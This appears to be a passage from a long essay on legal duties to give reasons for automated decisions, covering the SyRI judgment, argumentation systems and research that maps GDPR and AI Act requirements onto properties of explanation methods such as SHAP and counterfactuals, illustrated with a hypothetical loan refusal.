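A group of civil-society organisations sued. The government replied that SyRI merely compared existing files using a simple decision tree, but it would not disclose the model or the indicators, because people might then adapt their behaviour. The court found that it could not check the government's description. It also found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report if nobody could verify how the system had produced it. The analysts' review did not solve the problem, because their method of final selection was also secret.

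The court accepted that combating fraud was a pressing need, but held that the SyRI legislation was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" to justify the intrusion into people's private lives. The legislation therefore violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the organisations that sued.

The court reviewed legislation under the right to privacy, so its judgment is narrower than the ruling on the duty to give reasons that some accounts describe. It left open whether SyRI breached the GDPR or the right to a fair trial, and it did not order the government to publish the model. It also left room for other legal safeguards to compensate for secrecy. The court came closest to addressing reasons when it quoted an opinion of the Council of State, the Dutch government's legal adviser. According to that opinion,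 the user of a self-learning system does not understand why it finds a connection, so an authority that relies on it even in part cannot properly justify its decisions.

The court's criticism of the indicators shows that justification was missing as well as explanation. One official example of a suspicious pattern was a person who has several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registers several vehicles within a short time. The court objected that the government had not explained what verifiable information such examples were based on. Suppose a man got six points for the garages and five for the vehicles, and the threshold was ten. He could see from these figures exactly why the system had flagged him, but neither he nor a judge could see from them why renting garages is a good reason to suspect someone of benefit fraud.

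### Why a list of weights is not enough

A legal reason usually connects facts to a conclusion through a rule that has authority. Prajescu and Confalonieri use the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model, which divides an argument into six parts. The table applies his model to the city's refusal and compares each part with what the applicant could learn from her score and the weights.

| Part of the argument | In the city's refusal | Do the score and weights supply it? |
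|---|---|---|
| Claim | The city should refuse the loan | Yes, as a score below 40 |
| Premises (the facts) | She earns 45, owes 6 and has three years in her job | Yes, if she also sees her data |
| Warrant (the step from the facts to the claim) | People in this position are unlikely to repay | Only in part: they show how the model counts the facts, not whether it is right to |
| Backing (the authority for that step) | The scheme's rule on people who are unlikely to repay | No |
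| Qualifier (how certain the claim is) | "Probably" | Only if the city knows how often people with a score of 37 repay |
| Rebuttal (possible exceptions) | "Unless somebody guarantees the loan" | No |

Weights fail as reasons because they lack authority, not because they are too specific. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite the legal scholar Frederick Schauer for the view that a reason is normally broader than the decision it supports. A weight is broad in this sense, since everybody in the penalised postcodes loses five points. But the training procedure set the weight at −5 because that value fitted the records of past borrowers, and no rule of the scheme played any part.

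Bibal and colleagues conclude that a model used for administrative decisions would have to produce the relevant legal provisions along with its result. A decision tree, for example, would need a legal basis attached to each path. For a court judgment, the system would also have to answer the parties' arguments. In their shorter paper, they write that machine-learning algorithms are not designed to handle legal grounds and arguments directly.

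Researchers have built systems that come closer. Bibal and colleagues describe neural networks that take the facts of a criminal case and predict both the charge and the relevant articles of law, and another that generates judicial reasoning to support a given charge. These networks are black boxes, so a provision they cite may have had no influence on the prediction. Like the lawyer's letter about the one-year bar, the citation could then be correct in law without explaining how the system reached its result.

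### The case against machine explanations

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues go further and argue that explanations generated for the people affected by a model cannot do the work that reasons do in law. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The law asks for reasons in order to make decisions better and more just, to let people defend their rights, to respect the people on both sides as responsible agents, and to strengthen the decision-maker's authority.
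2. Reasons make decisions better by making an official take more care but, as mentioned earlier, they have no such effect on a model.
3. To defend her rights, a person needs an explanation that she can understand and rely on. Methods such as SHAP mostly produce clues for experts, and the organisation that chooses the method often has an interest in the outcome.
4. An official who gives reasons acts as a responsible agent and treats the other person as one. If a model replaces the official, the first effect disappears, and it is doubtful whether a machine can achieve the second.
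5. Machine explanations do strengthen authority, by making decisions easier to accept. But a human decision-maker is answerable for the reasons she gives and has to live with them in later cases, and a model isn't.
6. Machine explanations therefore fail at three of the law's purposes, and succeed at the fourth in a way that can mislead people.

The law's treatment of jurors, who need not give reasons for a verdict, lends some support to the claim that giving reasons improves decisions. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues suggest that the law can excuse jurors from giving reasons because they restrain one another by deliberating.

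But it is also the easiest claim to doubt, because people design and adopt models. Somebody at the city decided to include the postcode, and that decision affected every applicant. If she had known that thousands of refusal letters would mention the penalty, she might have left the postcode out. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues acknowledge that explanations could influence designers and organisations in this way. They think the effect is probably weaker than on a human decision-maker, but offer no evidence. It could equally be stronger, since a designer has more to lose from a bad rule than an official has from one bad decision.

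Their point about understandable and reliable explanations is largely about present methods. An applicant needs no expert to understand that she would have scored 42 without the postcode penalty, and a court can check this by running the model once. (It is still true that the city might choose not to tell her.)

The point about agency is strong if nobody at the city reads the refusals, but much weaker if an official checks the reasons, signs the letter and can change the decision. The argument therefore works best against an authority that sends out a model's explanation instead of its own reasons. It doesn't show that the explanation is useless to an official who has to write those reasons, or to an applicant who wants to challenge them.

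### Explanation as evidence

Some legal scholars give explanation this more modest role. As Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues report, Gianclaudio Malgieri argues that justifying an automated decision requires both explaining its logic and showing why the decision is legally acceptable. Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer call explanations intrinsic, because they depend only on the system, and justifications extrinsic, because they refer to a standard outside it. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues also describe an explanation as part of a justification.

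Suppose the city changes its rules to allow any fact that helps predict repayment, as long as its use doesn't discriminate unlawfully. To justify the applicant's refusal, the city could now argue in these steps:

- The rules allow facts that help predict repayment.
- The postcode took five points off her score, and without this she would have got the loan.
- Among past borrowers with similar incomes, debts and employment, 85 of 100 repaid in the penalised postcodes and 95 of 100 did elsewhere.
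- The penalty does not discriminate unlawfully against any group.

Only the second step explains the model. It can't justify the refusal on its own, but it shows what the city has to defend. If the city wrongly believed that her employment had decided the case, it would collect figures about employment and justify a decision it never made. If 95 of 100 had repaid in both groups of postcodes, the third step would fail and the refusal would no longer be justified. The last step is a legal judgment that needs evidence of its own, for instance about who lives in the penalised postcodes and whether the city could predict repayment equally well without using postcodes.

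This answers the objection to machine explanations to the extent that public authorities are willing to supply the rest of the argument. It also makes fidelity more important, because an error in the second step undermines the whole argument.

### Systems that reason with arguments

Another reply is to build systems that work with legal arguments from the start. Prajescu and Confalonieri consider these the best form of explanation for legal uses. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced the basic method, which ignores the content of arguments and records only which argument attacks which. An argument stands if other accepted arguments defeat everything that attacks it.

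The dispute about the postcode might look like this under the city's new rules:

- A: The city may refuse the loan, because the applicant scored less than 40.
- B: She would have scored 42 without the postcode penalty, which is unfounded. (Attacks A)
- C: People in the penalised postcodes repay less often. (Attacks B)
- D: The figures date from before the demolition of a housing block where many tenants failed to repay. (Attacks C)

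Nothing attacks D, so it stands and defeats C. B then has no attacker and defeats A, so the refusal is no longer justified. If the city adds newer figures that still show a difference, this new argument defeats D. C then stands again and defeats B, so the refusal is justified again. The applicant can see which point she has to answer next, which a list of weights would not show her.

The method does not always settle a dispute, as one of Prajescu and Confalonieri's own examples shows. A driver has hit a pedestrian who crossed on red. The driver argues that the pedestrian ran into the road unpredictably, and the pedestrian replies that there was time to stop. The driver then claims to have reacted as well as possible, and the pedestrian claims that the driver was distracted. These last two claims attack each other. Prajescu and Confalonieri let the pedestrian win because the pedestrian's five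 arguments form a larger set than the driver's four. But under Dung's definition, a preferred set is one to which nobody can add another argument without breaking the rules, regardless of how many it contains. On their list of attacks, there is a second such set, in which the driver did react as well as possible and the claim that the driver was at fault fails. The outcome depends on whether the driver was distracted, and somebody has to find that out. (Counting arguments would also reward whichever side had the patience to make more of them.)

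A variant of the method assigns each argument a value, such as consumer protection or fairness, and lets the more important value prevail. In Prajescu and Confalonieri's example, a customer wants his bank to refund an unauthorised payment. They rank consumer protection first, and note that this shows which side is favoured before anyone has considered all the arguments. The decisive normative reason is therefore in the ranking, which the system can't supply. Courts may rank values differently, and their rankings can change.

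Prajescu and Confalonieri acknowledge that putting law into this form takes a lot of work, that the arguments can contain biases, and that the approach still needs testing in real judicial settings. If the system decides by weighing the arguments, they are the real reasons for the result. But if a neural network decides and a separate program then builds arguments to defend the decision, the city has the same problem as with the letter about the one-year bar.

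### Who has to supply the legal reasons

The company that built the city's model can report that a penalised postcode takes five points off an applicant's score and how well the score predicts repayment, but it can't decide whether the city may use postcodes. The justification for using them has to come from whoever makes the scheme's rules and from the officials who adopt the model under those rules. They can write most of it once, before anyone applies, stating which rule allows each feature, what evidence supports it, and why the threshold is 40. In the SyRI case, the legislature was partly responsible because the law itself lacked the safeguards the court was looking for.

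The rest depends on the individual. An official has to check that the recorded facts are correct, apply the rule to them, and answer what the applicant says, for example about the demolished housing block. The official needs the power to depart from the score, since otherwise answering the applicant can't change the decision. If a court had to supply the missing reasons, they would come too late for the applicant, who needs them to decide whether to sue.

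A private lender has no general duty of this kind. It has to justify its postcode penalty only if the penalty might breach a particular law, such as a ban on discrimination. A public authority must be ready to give a legal ground in every case. Nobody could have found one for the postcode penalty under the city's original rules, however well they understood the model. The city would have had to remove the penalty and, unless it invoked the one-year bar, give the applicant her loan on a score of 42.

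## Attempts to match legal duties with technical properties

An engineer building the lender's explanation software needs to know which properties the explanations must have, and how much of each. She can't learn much about either from a phrase like "meaningful information about the logic involved". Since 2024, at least four groups of researchers have tried to translate legal duties into lists of properties.

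### Seventeen properties and four legal tasks

Meike Nauta and other computer scientists reviewed research on explanations published up to the end of 2020 and extracted twelve properties:

- fidelity, coverage, repeatability, stability and contrastiveness;
- how much the explanation says about interactions between features, how long it is, and how it presents its content;
- whether it states how certain the model or the explanation is;
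- whether it suits its recipient, agrees with what people already believe, and lets the recipient adjust it.

Fresz and colleagues, a team of computer scientists and lawyers, adopted this list in 2024. They added five properties that depend more on how an organisation uses explanations: agreement between several methods, computing time, scope, a procedure for objections, and a lasting record. They then asked what four people with different legal tasks would need.

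Suppose a lender's director buys another company's loans because a model predicted that the borrowers would repay, and most of them don't. She may have to compensate the lender unless she can prove that she took proper care. In its *ISION* judgment of 2011, Germany's Federal Court of Justice let directors rely on an outside expert if the expert is independent and qualified, the director discloses all the relevant facts, and she checks the advice for plausibility. Legal scholars broadly agree that these conditions should also apply to a model's advice, but they disagree about how a director could check the plausibility of a black box's output. Fresz and colleagues think that explanations could make such a check possible.

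The others are a person contesting an automated decision under the GDPR, a manufacturer or seller who wants to rule out defects in a model, and a buyer who wants to prove a defect. The table shows which properties Fresz and colleagues consider necessary for each.

| Properties | Director | Person contesting a decision | Manufacturer or seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, stated certainty, detail on interactions, adjustability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
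| Coverage, contrastiveness | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agreement between methods, lasting record | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Repeatability, brevity, suitability for the recipient | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Procedure for objections | No | Yes | No | No |
| Stability, presentation, agreement with existing beliefs, computing time | No | No | No | No |

(Scope is not a yes-or-no question. The person contesting a decision needs an explanation of that decision, while the manufacturer and the buyer also have to look at the whole model and its training data.)

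A manufacturer does not need full coverage to find a defect, because even a test that shows only whether a model uses gender can reveal one. Showing that a model has no defects is much harder because it requires a global explanation that is true everywhere. Fresz and colleagues know of no feasible way to produce one for a black box, so they recommend interpretable models for this purpose.

A buyer may also have to find the cause of a defect. Suppose the lender bought its model, and the postcode penalty exists only because the supplier recorded some repaid loans as unpaid. An attribution would show the penalty but not the mistake that caused it. For buyers, Fresz and colleagues recommend methods that trace an output to the training examples that influenced it.

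For a refused applicant, they recommend counterfactuals together with attributions, because a counterfactual alone reveals little about how the decision was made. This recommendation came ten months before the judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and fits it well.

### Where present methods fall short

Fresz and colleagues conclude that current methods do not fully meet the legal requirements, especially on fidelity and estimates of certainty. Because few methods guarantee fidelity, they suggest running several and checking whether the results agree, though they concede that agreement is not proof. Suppose the lender compares its applicant only with people from penalised postcodes. SHAP then attributes 0 points to her postcode, and a method that multiplies each slope by her distance from the same baseline also gives −5 × (1 − 1) = 0, so the results agree even though neither shows the penalty.

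An estimate of certainty can concern the model's output or the explanation. The applicant could learn from the first kind whether her refusal was a close call, and from the second how far she can rely on the reasons in the letter. The lender could base the second kind on a test of similar letters, for instance one that found 90 out of 100 to be true. Estimates of the model's certainty can also help attackers discover whose data the lender used for training, so Fresz and colleagues suggest limiting how many explanations a person can request.

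The GDPR probably does not require either kind. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice did not ask for estimates of certainty. Fresz and colleagues seem to reason that because the law is meant to let people contest decisions, and such estimates would help them do so, the estimates are necessary. But a free lawyer would also help an applicant, and a lender does not break the law by failing to provide one. A "yes" in the table is better read as a claim about what would serve the law's aim.

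Seventeen properties are also a lot to design for. In 2025, *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, by Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, reduced them to six: faithfulness, robustness, intuitiveness, verifiability, actionability and scalability. Verifiability here means that an expert can compare the explanation with what she already knows, and scalability means that a computer can produce explanations of large models in a reasonable time. The paper includes a chart in which users start from one of the AI Act's high-risk areas and the recipient's role, then follow arrows to the properties that matter most.

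For a refused loan applicant, the chart leads to faithfulness, verifiability, intuitiveness and actionability. This list is much more manageable, but it leaves almost no place for contesting a decision. Krutský and colleagues assume that the person affected mainly wants to understand how to change the decision, and they assign checks of legal compliance to auditors, providers and deployers. They also leave out the procedure for objections because it belongs to the whole system and not to the explanation method. They are right about that, but an engineer could follow the chart and still build software that only tells applicants what to change about themselves, such as their income.

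### Five technical and five legal criteria

Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues drew up separate technical and legal lists, then compared them. For the technical list, they started from three well-known publications, went through related papers and kept five properties that they describe as common to all of them, though they cite only one when defining homogeneity. For the legal list, they started from three surveys of European law, added the distinction between explaining and justifying, then reread the legislation.

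| Legal criterion | What it asks | Technical counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Normativity | Does the explanation contain what the applicable laws demand? | None |
| Purposefulness | Does it serve the aims of those laws? | None |
| Truthfulness | Is the information accurate and complete? | Fidelity, accuracy, stability, homogeneity |
| Intelligibility | Can the recipient understand it? | Comprehensibility |
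| Accessibility | Can the recipient easily find and obtain it? | None |

Four of the five technical properties therefore serve a single legal criterion. Three legal criteria have no technical counterpart, so even thorough measurement of an explanation's technical properties would not show whether the explanation meets them.

Normativity shows why. Suppose the lender also runs an online marketplace for loans, and explains both its ranking of offers and its refusals by naming the two most important features and their relative weight. This could satisfy the marketplace rules, which require only the main parameters, but it is not enough for a refusal under the GDPR if postcode was the third most important feature. The two explanations might have exactly the same fidelity.

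An explanation can also be inaccessible. If the lender puts a true and clear explanation in its customer portal but closes an applicant's account when it rejects her application, she will never see it.

Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues arrange the criteria in three layers, which work as steps. For the lender's applicant, they might go like this:

1. The lender identifies the law and its aim. The GDPR applies, and the applicant must be able to contest the refusal, so the lender rules out any method that reports only the two largest contributions.
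2. It drafts an explanation and checks whether the draft is truthful, intelligible and accessible, using the technical properties where they help.
3. It returns to the law and asks whether the applicant can now contest the decision. She knows that her postcode cost her five points but not why the lender considers postcodes, so the lender adds its reasons and, if necessary, starts again.

The last step is the most useful part of the scheme because it treats the output of an explanation method as a draft. But the scheme has no rule for when the lender can stop revising. Truthfulness requires fidelity, yet the mapping doesn't specify how much, so the lender can't use it to decide whether a surrogate that agrees with the model on 92 of 100 applicants is truthful enough. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues also didn't try the scheme on a real method. Their diagrams compare imaginary explanations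 with randomly assigned values.

They consider this lack of legal thresholds unavoidable because the legal criteria, unlike the measurable technical properties, are qualitative by nature and can be assessed only in a particular situation.

### Scores for compliance with the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, cite that mapping as the basis for their legal analysis but still calculate a compliance score. They rated ten widely used methods from 1 to 5 on each of seven properties. One of them, a legal expert, decided which properties each provision of the AI Act requires. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5.

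The properties fall into three groups: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. After dividing the ratings by 5, they calculate

group score = sum of (legal weight × rating) ÷ sum of legal weights

and average the groups that the provision requires. For Article 86, they treat five properties as relevant. An explanation should name only features that mattered, omit none that mattered, be stable and be short, and should to some extent resist manipulation. Anchors, a method that looks for a short rule which almost guarantees the result, has ratings of 1 for stability and 3 for resistance to manipulation. Its robustness score is therefore (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) ÷ 1.5 = 0.33.

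The table applies their formula to all nine methods that can explain a single decision. (The tenth shows only average effects across many people.)

| Method | Form of explanation | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Attributions | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | Short rule | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | Rules, guided by SHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
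| CEM | Features whose presence or absence decides the result | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | Several counterfactuals | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| ICE | Curve for one feature | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| RuleFit | Rules and weights | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Decision tree | Surrogate | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| LIME | Attributions | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Sovrano and colleagues list SHAP, Anchors and RuleSHAP as the top three, although RuleSHAP ties with CEM and DiCE for third place. SHAP also comes first for the other provisions they examined, which concern technical documentation and instructions to the organisations that use a system.

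Anchors ranks second despite having the lowest possible rating for stability, which Sovrano and colleagues mark as mandatory, because averaging lets its brevity make up for its instability. Legal duties don't usually allow this kind of trade-off. A lender can't excuse a false explanation by pointing out that it was brief. If every mandatory property needed a rating of at least 3, only SHAP and RuleSHAP would pass.

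The ratings are also uncertain. Sovrano and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a first draft, then revised it using the research literature. They changed every rating it had proposed, but the draft may still have influenced them. They found that changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not alter the ranking, though that test did not vary the ratings. If Anchors had a 4 for brevity instead of a 5, its total would be 0.61 and it would fall from second place to fifth.

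Sovrano and colleagues say that the scores are not proof of compliance and that the ratings are meaningful only in comparison with the other methods. They also write that a score can be read as a percentage of alignment with the regulation, which is hard to reconcile with these caveats. A method with none of the properties would be rated 1 on each and would therefore be 20% aligned.

A more basic limitation is that these attempts score methods rather than the particular explanation an applicant receives. SHAP gets the same 0.80 whether the lender compares her with all applicants or only with those from penalised postcodes, although in the second case the explanation no longer shows the postcode penalty. The score also leaves out half of what Article 86 requires, the lender's duty to explain the system's role in the decision. A method that examines only the model cannot show whether a loan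 officer followed the model's output.

Nobody tested the explanations on readers. Sovrano and colleagues deliberately leave out how an organisation presents the information, because they think the law mainly concerns content and reasonable clarity. They measure complexity by judging how short a method's output tends to be.

### What legal experts made of real explanations

Two of the researchers who made the five-by-five mapping had also helped run the "explanation dialogues", in which State and colleagues showed explanations to experts on the GDPR and automated decisions. The team contacted about thirty experts and obtained nine questionnaires and six interviews of about half an hour each.

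Each expert played the role of a bank's in-house legal adviser. The bank's model was trained on real German credit data and was right about 81.5% of the time. Each expert saw a SHAP chart of the model as a whole and explanations of individual refusals from two of three methods (SHAP, DiCE and LORE). LORE gives one rule for the refusal and another for approval. The experts judged the explanations for one customer whom the model had rightly classified as high-risk and one whom it had wrongly classified. The table summarises their answers to the multiple-choice questions.

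| Explanation | Experts | Clear to an average person? | Enough to contest the decision? | Enough to check that it was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, whole model | 9 | No | No | No |
| SHAP, one refusal | 8 | Evenly divided | Evenly divided | No |
| DiCE | 6 | Mostly no | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE | 4 | Evenly divided | No or undecided | Divided |

SHAP scored clearly highest for Article 86, but it did no better here than a method with a lower score. One expert suspected that the chart of the whole model was misleading, because it seemed to suggest that moving money from a savings account to a current account would improve a customer's chances. Another thought that DiCE's counterfactuals would please customers by showing them how to improve their creditworthiness, but would not help anyone assess the risk of discrimination.

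The experts gave much the same answers whether the model had classified the customer correctly or incorrectly. Several said they needed to know how the model worked, whatever the outcome. In the interviews, two argued strongly for adding a justification to the explanation. One said that such explanations mostly lack the arguments a person would want to make.

These results don't refute the scores. The study was about the GDPR, not Article 86, and it included only four opinions of LORE. The experts also saw charts and tables much as the software produced them, with a short description, whereas Sovrano and colleagues treat such output as raw material for a clearer letter. SHAP's output could be the best raw material even if a bank's lawyer would not send the chart itself to a customer. However, State and colleagues assumed that the bank provided the explanations voluntarily and did not manipulate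 them, which favoured the explanations.

The experts found the explanations incomplete as well as hard to understand, because they omitted information a person needs to exercise her rights, such as the motives behind the decision. A clearer letter presenting the same SHAP values would still lack that information.

### Where the mappings agree

The mappings cover different laws, so some differences between them are unsurprising. The table compares what each would require for a refused loan applicant.

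| Property | Fresz and colleagues (GDPR) | Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (EU law) | Krutský and colleagues (AI Act) | Sovrano and colleagues (Article 86) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comprehensibility | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as brevity |
| Coverage | Yes | Yes, as part of truthfulness | Yes, as part of faithfulness | No, beyond omitting nothing that mattered |
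| Contrastiveness | Yes | Not listed | As part of actionability | Not listed |
| Actionability | As a procedure for objections | Through the purpose of the law | Yes, to change the outcome | Not listed |
| Stability | No | Yes | Not for her main purpose | Yes |

All four groups require fidelity and some form of comprehensibility, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently. Krutský and colleagues built on Fresz and colleagues' list, and the other two groups both drew on the 2022 review *What Makes a Good Explanation?* for their technical properties. Michael Lognoul, the legal scholar who helped develop the scores, also co-wrote one of the surveys from which Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues started. Still, the agreement is probably right, since European law requires nearly the same thing when it obliges the lender to explain, in an intelligible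 form, the principles it actually applied.

The groups differ most over stability, which means giving similar people similar explanations. Fresz and colleagues don't find it necessary for any of their four tasks, while Sovrano and colleagues consider it mandatory under every provision they examined. Neither Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR nor Article 86 of the AI Act mentions stability, so each group had to infer whether it is required. Fresz and colleagues have the better case for a single applicant, whose explanation should differ from a similar applicant's if the model treats the two differently. Stability is more useful to a regulator who compares many explanations.

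On this evidence, the mappings are most reliable where the law is explicit, which is also where engineers need them least. Where the law sets no explicit requirement, the mappings reflect researchers' views about what would serve its aims. Those views can be a good argument in court, but the lender can't treat them as an established rule.

### What a property score can show

A bad result on a fidelity test can be strong evidence that a lender has broken the law. For example, the model might still refuse an applicant at the income that the lender's letter said was sufficient. Similarly, the lender will struggle to argue that the letter is intelligible if 80 of 100 ordinary readers wrongly take it to mean that the applicant's address didn't matter.

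A good result proves much less, since a letter that mentions only income can pass every test of fidelity and clarity. Even a letter that names all four features may arrive too late or come from a lender that ignores objections. A good average over many letters also can't show that one applicant's letter was true, because it may be one of the few false ones.

Guidance from regulators points the same way, because it mostly lists contents instead of properties. According to State and colleagues, the guidelines of the European data protection authorities recommend that a controller tell people:

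- which categories of data it uses;
- why it considers them;
- how it builds any profile, including the statistics behind it;
- why the profile is relevant to the decision;
- how it uses the profile to decide.

An explanation method can help with the first item and parts of the third and fifth. The lender has to answer the second and fourth itself, because the model contains no reason for considering postcodes.

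Technical standards could fill part of the gap. Fresz and colleagues hoped that documents such as ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international specification then in draft, would clarify what the AI Act means by "sufficient transparency". A standard for refusal letters could require lenders to run every counterfactual through the model before sending it, to state the baseline used for every attribution, and to test sample letters on people like those who will receive them. Engineers could implement these requirements and an authority could check them, but whether the lender may use postcodes would still be a legal question.
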